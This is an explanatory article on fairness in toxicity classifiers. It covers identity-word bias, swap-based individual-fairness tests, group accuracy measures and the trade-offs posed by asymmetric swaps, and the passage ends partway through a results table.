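# Individual fairness and group fairness in toxicity classifiers: what each demands and where they conflict

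## How toxicity classifiers work and why identity words mislead them

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a piece of text, usually an online comment, from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or abusive. Websites use the score to delete comments, hold them for a human moderator, or decide what a moderator looks at first. The best-known fault of these models is that they give high scores to harmless comments that mention a group people often insult online. The standard example is "I am a gay man."

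People who want to fix this fault have proposed two different requirements. Individual fairness requires that similar texts be classified similarly. Here, that means exchanging one identity word (a word or short phrase naming a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "white") for another should not change the classification. Group fairness requires the classifier to be equally accurate on comments about different groups. Training a model for either kind of fairness improved both in some experiments but not in others.

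### What does the moderating in late 2026

Most of the research concerns fine-tuned classifiers, which developers build by taking a neural network, usually one pretrained on general text, and training it further on comments that people have labelled. The most widely known is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a toxicity score for any comment a site sends it. It will run until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure, since academics had used the service to measure toxicity as well as to moderate it.

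Large language models are taking over much of this work. An operator can write the rules in ordinary prose and ask a general model whether a comment breaks them, without a labelled training set. Users of the forum software Discourse who asked what should replace Perspective got roughly that advice. Meta is making a much larger change. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes new enforcement tools built on large language models, and *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, June 2026) reports that AI already does 50% of the company's content review. Some developers also use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to check text, often a chatbot's inputs or outputs, against a safety policy.

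Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the new systems work. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. That average doesn't show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board announced research into how platforms can use language models while protecting free expression.

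### From raters' opinions to a verdict

The experiments comparing the two notions of fairness mostly used fine-tuned classifiers, which depend on the labels people gave the training comments. The largest public collection is Civil Comments, which has about 1.8 million comments from online forums. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw built and released it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Raters labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The guidelines defined toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation.

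Raters disagree, so the dataset records the fraction who call a comment toxic. If 7 out of 10 do, a system trained on the data might predict a 70% likelihood that the comment is toxic, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains. Researchers then turn the fraction into a yes-or-no label. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) follow the usual practice of labeling a comment toxic if its average rating is 0.5 or more and non-toxic otherwise. The median comment had four raters, so two toxic ratings are enough to label it toxic, while a comment with one gets the same label as a comment with none. Ashktorab and colleagues also note that raters agreed much more about harmless comments than about toxic ones.

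Toxicity labels also depend on who the raters are. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared specialised pools of raters with a control pool. African American raters found 4.5% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.2% for the control pool. For LGBTQ raters, the figures were 5.3% and 6.6%. Each specialised pool disagreed with the control pool about toxicity on more than 12% of comments. A toxicity classifier's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with a particular set of raters, and would be somewhat different with another set.

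The 0.5 cut-off on the ratings is separate from the decision threshold, which the operator applies to the classifier's score. A site that flags everything above 0.3 will catch more abuse than one that flags above 0.8, but it will also flag more harmless comments. The threshold also affects whether a bias in the scores shows up in the site's decisions. Suppose harmless comments containing "gay" tend to score 0.6 and other harmless comments 0.2. A site with a threshold of 0.5 will flag most of the first group and few of the second, while a site with a threshold of 0.8 will let most of both through.

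The effect of a biased score also depends on how the site uses it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagine a model that scores comments containing "gay" as too toxic. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, the bias puts people at a disadvantage when they discuss topics where the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may not harm any commenter. Dixon and colleagues therefore call the fault in the model "unintended bias" and reserve "unfair" for its effects in use, though most later papers use "fairness" for both.

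### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 invented comments, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier that produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-toxic comments | 45 | 855 | 900 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Toxic accuracy, also called the true positive rate, is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Non-toxic accuracy, also called the true negative rate, is the share of non-toxic comments that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 87.5%. Plain accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%.

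Plain accuracy is high here, but even a program that answers "non-toxic" every time would score 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 comments are non-toxic. Its accuracy would be 0% on toxic comments and 100% on non-toxic ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. On Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, the same program would reach 92% plain accuracy. Ashktorab and colleagues gave this warning to the 24 machine learning practitioners they asked to choose between classifiers.

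Balanced accuracy can also give the same score to two classifiers that differ greatly in their effect on people whose harmless comments are removed. A second classifier with 95% accuracy on toxic comments and 80% on non-toxic ones would also score 87.5%, but it would flag 180 harmless comments, while the first flags 45.

### How an identity word comes to count as evidence

Dixon and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, found the identity-word problem in models they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The corresponding figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual" and 0.3% and 0.06% for "queer". But "feminist" was as common in toxic comments as it was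 overall, and "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere.

Civil Comments is more than ten times larger and shows the same pattern. The counts below come from Ashktorab and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Comments containing | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lesbian" | 156 | 325 | 32% |
| "gay" | 1,860 | 4,390 | 30% |
| "black" | 4,470 | 14,830 | 23% |
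| "white" | 8,641 | 29,767 | 22% |
| "muslim" | 2,274 | 8,257 | 22% |
| "christian" | 1,284 | 8,496 | 13% |
| "american" | 3,893 | 34,267 | 10% |
| "canadian" | 1,993 | 30,979 | 6% |
| All comments | 144,334 | 1,660,540 | 8% |

Training adjusts a model so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible across the dataset. A comment in the dataset that contains "gay" is nearly four times as likely to be toxic as one picked at random, so a model that raises its score when the word appears will, on average, match the labels better. But 70% of the comments containing "gay" are harmless, and the model scores them too high when the word outweighs everything else in the sentence.

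A common training practice increases this skew. Because toxic comments are rare, Ashktorab and colleagues followed earlier studies in training their standard model on batches with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, to prevent poor performance on the rare class. Based on the counts above, about 83% of the comments containing "gay" in such batches would be toxic, compared with 57% of those containing "american", so "gay" alone predicts the label fairly well within the batches.

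Dixon and colleagues tested whether the imbalance causes the bias or merely accompanies it. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, to the training data. They chose the passages so that the balance of toxic and non-toxic examples for the skewed identity words would match the rest of the data. For a control model, they added 4,620 article passages picked at random. They then measured how far the false alarm rate for each identity word differed from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The imbalance therefore accounts for at least part of the bias, though much of the unevenness remained.

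The researchers wrote the word list for such tests by hand. The paper's text gives its length as 51 terms, but the charts show 50, the number later studies use. The list covers sexuality and gender, religion, race, nationality, age and disability; 47 entries are single words and three are phrases ("african american", "middle aged", "middle eastern"). It has become a default in this field, but it is rough. "Old" occurs in over 39,000 Civil Comments, surely often with no reference to anyone's age, while "nonbinary" occurs in two. "Atheist" and "feminist", which Dixon and colleagues counted in their Wikipedia data, are missing. About 14% of Civil Comments contain at least one of the listed words, and 11.9% of those are toxic, compared with 7.4% of the rest.

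Borkan and colleagues found the same problem in a product, Jigsaw's Perspective. They tested the first version of its toxicity model on simple synthetic sentences, comparing harmless ones containing "homosexual" with toxic ones about other identities. The model gave the toxic sentence the higher score only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. A later version, trained with the rebalancing technique, did so 91% of the time. On real comments, the later version improved mainly on short ones, where the original bias had been strongest and where Jigsaw had added most of the new training data. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths.

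### Two complaints about the same model

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example of the first complaint, that the model judged a sentence by its identity word. The paper's baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Only one word differs, so that word must have caused the gap, and this pair of sentences is enough to support the complaint.

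The other complaint is that the model judges comments about this group less accurately than it judges comments in general. Testing this requires counting the model's errors on a large set of labeled comments about the group, because a pair of sentences is not enough. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of all harmless comments but 25% of harmless comments about Muslims. The complaint then holds, whether or not any single flag can be traced to the word "Muslim".

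A single model can have both problems. *SenSeI* (2020), a paper on a training method for individual fairness, criticizes classifiers trained on identity-related comments for performing poorly on comments about some identities and for using words such as "gay" to flag a comment.

In either case the "group" is a set of texts, chosen by the identity they mention rather than by who wrote them. A gay man's comment about gardening is not in the group for "gay". Dixon and colleagues defined bias this way partly because sites seldom know who their commenters are. Researchers find the texts by searching for keywords or by asking people to read them. Borkan and colleagues had raters mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the Civil Comments, which catches phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a word search would miss. Of the comments marked as mentioning homosexual people, 28% were toxic, close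 to the figure for the word "gay", but so were 23% of those mentioning heterosexual people. Comments that mention sexual orientation seem to be unusually hostile whichever orientation they name, so a classifier may do badly on them for reasons beyond the identity word.

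## Measuring individual fairness by swapping identity words

A researcher can measure how an identity word affects a comment's toxicity score by changing only that word and scoring the comment again. This test is a special case of a more general definition of fairness that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* with advertisers, lenders and universities in mind.

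### Similar inputs, similar outputs

In Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness, what counts as similar depends on the task. Later papers usually write the requirement as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f(x) and f(x′) are their scores, d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs, and L is a constant that sets how strict the condition is. If L is 1, two comments at a distance of 0.1 can differ in score by at most 0.1. The condition must hold for every pair of inputs. Dwork and colleagues wrote it without L, which is the same as setting L to 1.

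Their classifier gives each individual a probability of each outcome, and the condition limits how far those probabilities differ between individuals. A toxicity score between 0 and 1 fits this form well, but a yes-or-no verdict does not, because it has to jump from one answer to the other. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What’s Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if the inputs form a continuous, connected space, a yes-or-no rule satisfies the condition only if it gives everybody the same answer. Researchers therefore mostly apply the condition to scores, but a site that uses a threshold of 0.5 still gives opposite verdicts to comments scoring 0.49 and 0.51.

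What the definition requires depends almost entirely on the choice of d. If d is large for every pair, any classifier passes, and if it is zero for every pair, only a constant one does. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organization might propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They also said that justifying the availability of such a distance was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ben-David and colleagues argue that the definition "outsources" the question of what is fair to whoever picks the distance. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, likewise observe that the principle is usable only after someone specifies which individuals to compare.

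Obvious ways to measure the distance between two texts, such as counting the words that differ, don't work for individual fairness. "I love my Muslim neighbours" and "I hate my Muslim neighbours" differ by one word, but a toxicity classifier should score them far apart.

The identity swap avoids most of this difficulty by setting the distance for only a small set of pairs. Two comments that differ only in the identity word are at distance zero, which Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow for different inputs. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero whatever L is, so the two comments must get exactly the same score. The test sets no limit on how much the scores can differ for any other pair.

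Exact equality is hard to achieve with a neural network, so researchers allow a tolerance. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds one to the general condition, letting outputs differ by at most the distance plus a small constant τ. When the distance is zero, the scores may differ by at most τ.

### The swap gap and prediction consistency

Garg and colleagues define fairness for text classifiers in this form. A classifier is fair, for a tolerance ε, if

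|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every swapped version x′ of it. They call the property counterfactual token fairness. "Counterfactual" refers to the question of what the score would have been had the comment named another group, and a token is a word or other unit of text.

Each swapped version of a comment exchanges two words from a list of identity words, replacing every occurrence of one with the other and vice versa. The test repeats this for every pair of words on the list. With a list of 50, a comment containing one listed word has 49 swapped versions, and a comment containing two has 97. A comment with no listed word has none, so the test excludes it.

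A classifier fails the definition if even one pair of comments violates it, so researchers also measure how far a classifier falls short. The swap gap, which Garg and colleagues call the counterfactual token fairness gap, is calculated in two steps. The absolute differences between a comment's score and the scores of its swapped versions are averaged, and the results are then averaged over all comments that have swapped versions. *SenSeI* reports prediction consistency, the share of comments whose verdict is the same for all 50 versions, including the original.

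*SenSeI* also reports a "CTF score" and credits it to Garg and colleagues, but calculates it differently, by averaging the standard deviation of each comment's 50 scores. The result isn't comparable with a swap gap from another paper. *When to Invoke* (2026) proposes two more indicators for language models that assess toxicity, Sentence Fairness Variance and Entity Fairness Dispersion.

Garg and colleagues published their baseline model's scores for five versions of one sentence. The model had no fairness training. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

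| Sentence | Score | Difference from "gay" | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | | Yes | Yes |
| "Some people are Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.52 | No | Yes |
| "Some people are Jewish" | 0.28 | 0.70 | No | No |
| "Some people are Christian" | 0.04 | 0.94 | No | No |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.96 | No | No |

If these five words were the whole list, the swap gap for "Some people are gay" would be the average of the four differences:

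(0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.78

The same calculation starting from "Some people are Jewish" gives about 0.35. The swap gap of a dataset therefore depends partly on which groups its commenters wrote about. The standard deviation in *SenSeI* is 0.35 for these scores, regardless of which sentence is the original.

The sentence fails prediction consistency at both thresholds, since the classifier flags one version at 0.5 and two at 0.3. But the size of the difference between two scores is a poor guide to whether the verdicts differ. At a threshold of 0.3, the "gay" and "Muslim" versions get the same verdict even though their scores are 0.52 apart, while the "Muslim" and "Jewish" versions get different verdicts with scores only 0.18 apart. Without "gay", the remaining four versions would be consistent at 0.5 and inconsistent at 0.3, although their swap gap would be the same at both thresholds.

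Averaging can also hide a severe problem with a single word. Suppose 48 of a comment's 49 swapped versions score the same as the original and one scores 0.98 higher. The comment's swap gap is 0.02, which looks excellent. But at almost any threshold, the 0.98 difference would change the classification, so the comment would fail prediction consistency.

Reporting both measures seems best. The swap gap doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful to a developer who doesn't know how sites will use the scores. A site that has already chosen a threshold should care more about prediction consistency, because a smaller gap may not change any of its decisions.

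### Setting up a swap test

Two teams can run a swap test on the same classifier and get quite different numbers, because the test involves several choices.

The word list matters most. The usual list is the 50 words that Dixon and colleagues compiled. Prediction consistency can fall but never rise as a list grows, because a comment fails if even one version gets a different prediction. In *SenSeI*, the ordinary classifier, with no fairness training, was consistent on 62% of comments across 50 versions. The paper also tested classifiers that predict people's occupations from short biographies, where the only swap was between male and female names and pronouns. The ordinary classifier was consistent on 94% of those biographies. The tasks differ in other ways too, but *SenSeI* gives the single type of swap as a reason for the higher figure.

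The researcher also needs sentences to put the words in, which can come from templates or natural comments. Borkan and colleagues used 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, and *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses short phrases such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". In a template, the rest of the sentence determines whether it is toxic, so the researcher knows that the score should stay the same when the identity term changes. Natural comments are more realistic, since few people write like the templates, but a swap is more likely to turn them into nonsense.

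Garg and colleagues used both. They trained their models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and took the natural test comments from a private dataset from another forum, where identity words were more common. The swap gaps for their baseline model, measured with 35 of the 50 words, were:

| Test sentences | Swap gap |
|---|---|
| Templates, non-toxic | 0.180 |
| Templates, toxic | 0.061 |
| Natural comments, non-toxic | 0.140 |
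| Natural comments, toxic | 0.241 |

So the gap for one model varies fourfold depending on the test sentences. It is small for toxic templates, probably because an openly abusive word pushes the score close to 1 whichever group the sentence names. Garg and colleagues focus on non-toxic comments because swapping the identity word in a toxic comment is more likely to change whether it really is toxic.

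They also limited the test to comments of at most ten tokens, reasoning that swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts. This probably makes the classifier look worse than it would on comments of all lengths, because the identity word is a larger part of a short comment. Borkan and colleagues also found that the bias in Perspective was strongest in short comments. *SenSeI* does not limit comment length.

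Comments that mention two groups need their own swapping rule. For "my christian mother and muslim father", the pairwise method produces one version that exchanges the two words and others that replace only one of them, as in "my jewish mother and muslim father". When Garg and colleagues trained models on swaps, they instead replaced each identity word at random, which could produce "my canadian mother and blind father". Random replacement covers more combinations but changes the original comment more, which weakens the claim that the original and the swapped version are at distance zero.

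Finally, researchers keep some identity words out of training to test whether what a classifier learns carries over to words it wasn't trained on. A developer could get a swap gap of zero by replacing every listed word with the same placeholder before scoring, but this would do nothing for groups the list leaves out. Garg and colleagues randomly split the 47 single words into 35 for training and 12 held out, and used the three two-word phrases only for evaluation. In *SenSeI*, each training run used a random 25 of the 50 words and the test used all 50, so its consistency figures combine results for words used in training and words left out of it.

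Results on held-out words are easy to misread because the gap depends partly on which words are swapped. On non-toxic natural comments, Garg and colleagues' baseline had a gap of 0.140 for the 35 training words and 0.091 for the 12 held-out words. The baseline was not trained on swaps, so this difference can only come from the words themselves. If a model trained on swaps has a gap of 0.09 on the held-out words, it has therefore learned nothing that carries over to them, even though 0.09 is well below 0.140.

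### Allowing for the worst case

A swap test covers only the identity words on its list. *SenSeI* defines a broader requirement, distributional individual fairness, which replaces the list with a search for the most damaging change.

Imagine an adversary who can alter every comment a site receives, on the condition that the average distance between the originals and the altered versions is at most ε. The adversary chooses the alterations that change the classifier's outputs the most. The classifier h is fair, for tolerances ε and δ, if the average change in output is still at most δ:

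R(h) = the largest possible average of d_Y(h(X), h(X′)), where the average of d_X(X, X′) is at most ε

h is fair if R(h) ≤ δ

X is a comment drawn from those the site receives, X′ is its altered version, d_X measures the distance between inputs, and d_Y measures the distance between outputs.

Changing the requirement from "every pair" to "on average" lets researchers test it. They can estimate an average from a sample, but they cannot check every possible pair of comments, and a sample will not reveal a violation that affects a vanishingly small share of inputs. The new requirement is mostly weaker, but it is stricter in one respect. The adversary can change a few comments by much more than ε if it leaves most of them alone, because only the average change counts.

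The definition still gives a guarantee about most individual comments. For any positive τ, alterations of size ε or smaller can change the output by τ or more for at most a fraction δ/τ of comments. If δ is 0.05, for example, such alterations can change the score by 0.5 or more for at most 10% of comments.

This version needs an actual distance between comments, which *SenSeI* learns from swaps. The language model BERT turns each comment into a list of 768 numbers. *SenSeI* swaps identity words in the training comments, records how the numbers change, and finds the 25 main directions of change. The distance ignores movement in those directions and counts movement in all others. For the toxicity experiment, *SenSeI* set ε to zero, so the adversary could move only in the directions the distance ignores. The requirement also covers identity words missing from the list if, as hoped, they lie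 in roughly the same directions.

However, the adversary's altered comment is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so a violation is hard to show to a commenter or a regulator, who could immediately understand the "gay" and "straight" sentences. *SenSeI* uses ordinary word swaps to evaluate the finished classifiers.

### What swap tests miss

A classifier that gives every comment the same score passes all of these tests, with a swap gap of 0 and prediction consistency of 100%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Dwork and colleagues anticipated this by having the developer look for the most useful classifier among those that satisfy the fairness condition. Less extreme cases matter more in practice. A classifier that flagged "Some people are gay", "Some people are straight" and every other version of the sentence would be consistent but wrong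 each time. Swap tests don't use the labels, so they can't detect these errors, and a swap gap means little without an accuracy figure.

Swaps also produce nonsensical sentences. Because "old" is on the list, a swap can turn a comment about an old car into one about a muslim car. A low score for that sentence is little evidence of how the classifier treats Muslims. Garg and colleagues mention a related problem with "Christians go to church". A sensible counterpart would be "Jews go to temple", which a single-word swap can't produce.

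Swapping only the identity word can leave related details unchanged. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) tried to fix this by having a language model rewrite the comments. One of the original comments argues that headscarves are a cultural choice for Muslim women. Changing "Muslim" to "Jewish" would leave the headscarves in place. Given the instruction "make this not about Muslims", the model changed headscarves to yarmulkes and Muslim women to Jewish men. In another comment, it changed people "born transgender" to people "born left-handed".

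The model, a version of Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment. Automatic filters removed rewrites that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group. Human raters then judged whether each remaining rewrite was fluent, free of references to the group, as toxic or harmless as the original, and close enough to it in meaning.

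The rewrites read better, but they are less controlled. One turned a comment about the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar into one about Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. If the scores for those two comments differ, the cause could be the religion, the countries or the politics. Fryer and colleagues accept larger edits when first searching for problems but recommend close substitutions when comparing identities. They also suspect that classifiers built on large language models will be more sensitive to fluency and context. If so, crude word swaps would become less informative as these classifiers become more common in moderation.

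More basically, the test covers only comments that contain a listed word, about 14% of Civil Comments. A swap test would not detect that a classifier scores comments in African American English too high, because a dialect isn't a word that a researcher can swap. It also can't test comments that imply a group without naming it.

In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers whether a toxicity classifier's predictions on 900 misclassified comments looked biased with respect to gender. They then compared the answers with several automatic measures. The change in the prediction after swapping gendered words had a correlation of only 0.214 with the workers' judgments. A measure of the classifier's sensitivity to a list of gendered words had a similar correlation, 0.227.

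The measures that did best, at 0.358 and 0.374, used a second model, trained to predict which gender a comment mentions, to find the words that carry information about gender. These included obvious words such as "she" and "woman", but also "architecture" and "cheated". This is decent evidence that word lists miss much of what people perceive as bias. But the workers agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well any measure could do, and the sample contained only the classifier's mistakes.

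### The individual is a comment

*SenSeI* compares swap tests to a hiring experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious resumes that had randomly assigned names. Resumes with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. The method is the same, but the names in the experiment indicated who the applicants were, while the word "gay" in a comment indicates what the comment is about and could be written by anyone.

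Dwork and colleagues define individuals as the objects to be classified, so in toxicity classification the "individual" is a comment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and see an advantage in it. Social scientists have objected to asking what would have happened if a person had been of another race, since race is a social construct tied to much else in that person's life, whereas replacing a word in a text is well defined. But because a swap test compares comments rather than authors, a classifier can pass it and still treat gay and straight authors differently, for instance if they write about different subjects or in different styles.

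Ben-David and colleagues offer a criterion for deciding whether such a test measures individual fairness. They argue that all fairness notions rest on comparisons, but that with individual ones, a small, fixed number of cases is always enough to prove a classifier unfair, and no additional data can overturn the proof. Two cases are enough for the Lipschitz condition. Equal treatment of groups doesn't meet the criterion, because adding or removing comments can turn a fair result into an unfair one and back. The "gay" and "straight" sentences do meet it, since scores of 0.98 and 0.02 violate any reasonable tolerance regardless of what else is in the dataset.

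A swapped comment is usually one that nobody posted. Under Ben-David and colleagues' criterion, however, evidence should come from cases that actually occur, and they warn that counting hypothetical individuals may be overly conservative. If a site removes a comment, the commenter can show that the classifier would have passed a swapped version, but she usually can't point to another person whom the site treated better.

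Ben-David and colleagues also argue that a meaningful notion of individual fairness should identify who is mistreated, which the Lipschitz condition doesn't do. The swap gap would be the same if "straight" scored 0.98 and "gay" 0.02. A developer could also close the gap without helping anyone, by raising the score for "straight". They propose ranking the possible decisions. This is easy for harmless comments because staying up is better than removal. The mistreated comment in an inconsistent pair is then the one the classifier flags.

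Zhao and Ng propose scoring each individual instead of each pair. The score is the difference between the individual's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for similar individuals. They didn't design it for identity swaps, but it is easy to apply to the five sentences above by giving the other four equal weight. "Some people are gay" scores 0.78 above the average of the others and "Some people are straight" 0.42 below it, which shows which sentence the classifier treats worst. "Some people are Muslim" has a swap gap of 0.39 but is only 0.13 above the average, because the much higher score for "gay" cancels out the lower scores for the other three. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that differences can cancel, and present their score as a looser measure to use alongside pairwise comparison.

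## Deciding which swaps should leave the verdict unchanged

Swap tests assume that a comment and its swapped version deserve the same verdict, but sometimes they don't. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good toxicity classifier should score the first higher. Swaps that change whether a comment is toxic are called asymmetric. The Lipschitz condition allows the two comments' scores to differ because the distance between them isn't zero.

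### Where equal verdicts do harm

In "That's so gay", the identity word is itself the insult. In other comments, the word completes a stereotype. Calling a Muslim a terrorist because of his religion repeats a common slur against Muslims, while the same sentence about a Buddhist would mostly puzzle people. Garg and colleagues also note that changing the slogan "black power" to "white power" is likely to make a harmless comment toxic.

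Suppose a site requires the same verdict for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The classifier can flag both, which removes a harmless remark, or pass both, which leaves the insult up. Passing both takes protection away from gay readers but not straight readers, because hardly anyone uses "straight" as an insult.

Garg and colleagues found signs of this in their results. They compared their baseline with a model trained by logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the scores of a comment and its swapped versions. Among toxic test comments with identity words, the baseline caught 83 that the logit-pairing model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric swap. The logit-pairing model caught 20 that the baseline missed, none of which had an asymmetric swap.

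So asymmetric swaps explain about a third of the 83 losses. The other 56 probably occurred because the identity word had raised the score above the threshold before training but no longer did afterward.

People disagree about which swaps should change the verdict. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* says that a fair model should find "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" equally hateful. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, take as a premise that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype about the group, which implies the opposite for sentences like these. They call such judgments normative, unlike descriptive ones, which facts can settle, and ask researchers to state the values behind a test so that others can contest them. They also point out that moderators often decide how far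 to escalate a comment, not just whether to remove it. Two comments that both break the rules can therefore deserve different scores.

### Testing only harmless comments

Researchers could find asymmetric swaps by having people label the swapped comments as well as the originals. But with the usual list of 50 words, Civil Comments would produce over 12 million swapped versions, so they have looked for shortcuts.

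Garg and colleagues focus on comments that raters labeled non-toxic, because asymmetric swaps, which should change the verdict, are rarer among them for two reasons. First, a stereotype might be toxic about one group on a list of 50 and harmless about the other 49. All 49 swaps are asymmetric if the original comment names the stereotyped group, but only one is if it names another group. Second, people mostly write such sentences to attack the stereotyped group, so the harmless versions seldom occur in real data.

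The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the labels the dataset already has. But it allows swaps like "black power" to "white power", and it excludes openly hateful comments for which equal verdicts are clearly right. For example, a site that removes "I hate all Christians" should also remove "I hate all Muslims", but a test limited to harmless comments can't check whether it does.

The rule also failed when Garg and colleagues used it in training. They applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, hoping the model could still treat asymmetric swaps differently. The swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, not much above the 0.010 they got by applying the penalty to all comments.

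This happens because the network stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embedding in every comment. The easiest way to equalize scores on harmless comments is to make the embeddings of the identity words nearly the same. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction, was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.81 in a model trained with a stronger penalty on non-toxic comments only. A network that barely distinguishes "gay" from "straight" can't treat "That's so gay" as a special case. For identity words left out of training, the gap on toxic comments hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.068, which fits this explanation.

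Another shortcut is to swap only within a category, such as one religion for another. This prevents some nonsensical swaps, but it still allows "gay" to replace "straight" and "black" to replace "white", even where the change should alter the verdict. Audits of commercial moderation services have mostly avoided this problem by using neutral sentences. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) matches each of 34 words for marginalized groups with one word for a dominant group, in templates such as "Being Black is fun" and "Being White is fun". A person can check 34 pairs by hand, but the test doesn't cover insults. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) describes building toxic pairs as possible but too demanding for the project.

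### Keeping only plausible swaps

A language model can estimate how likely a sentence is by multiplying the probabilities it gives each word after the words before it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, used this to filter swaps. They keep a swapped version x′ of a comment x only if

P(x′) ≥ P(x)

where P is the probability according to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The idea is that GPT-2 has absorbed society's stereotypes, so it should find a sentence about terrorism less likely when "Muslim" gives way to another group. The filter then drops that swap, and training doesn't force the two scores together.

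*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) checked the filter against human judgment. The researchers took 500 posts, from about 2 million on the social network Gab, in which GPT-2 rated the original identity word as more likely than every alternative. Serving as annotators themselves, they saw these posts with the word missing and picked it from four options 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that GPT-2 can detect wording tied to one group. In a harder test, the annotators saw two possible swaps and chose which better preserved the post's hatefulness and likelihood. They agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

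The filter improved training. On a set of labeled Gab posts, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts it catches with the share of its flags that are right, was 73.3 both without swap training and with the filtered swaps. Training on swaps of only the non-hateful posts reduced it to 70.0. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the score was 78.5 without swap training, 82.0 with the filtered swaps and 77.6 with swaps of only the non-hateful posts.

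It is much less clear that the filter preserves differences where they belong. The 2020 experiments measured swap gaps on two kinds of sentences, neutral templates and stereotyped statements, after training on Stormfront posts:

| Swaps used in training | Gap on neutral templates | Gap on stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Swaps of non-hateful posts only | 0.07 | 0.05 |
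| Plausible swaps only | 0.04 | 0.04 |

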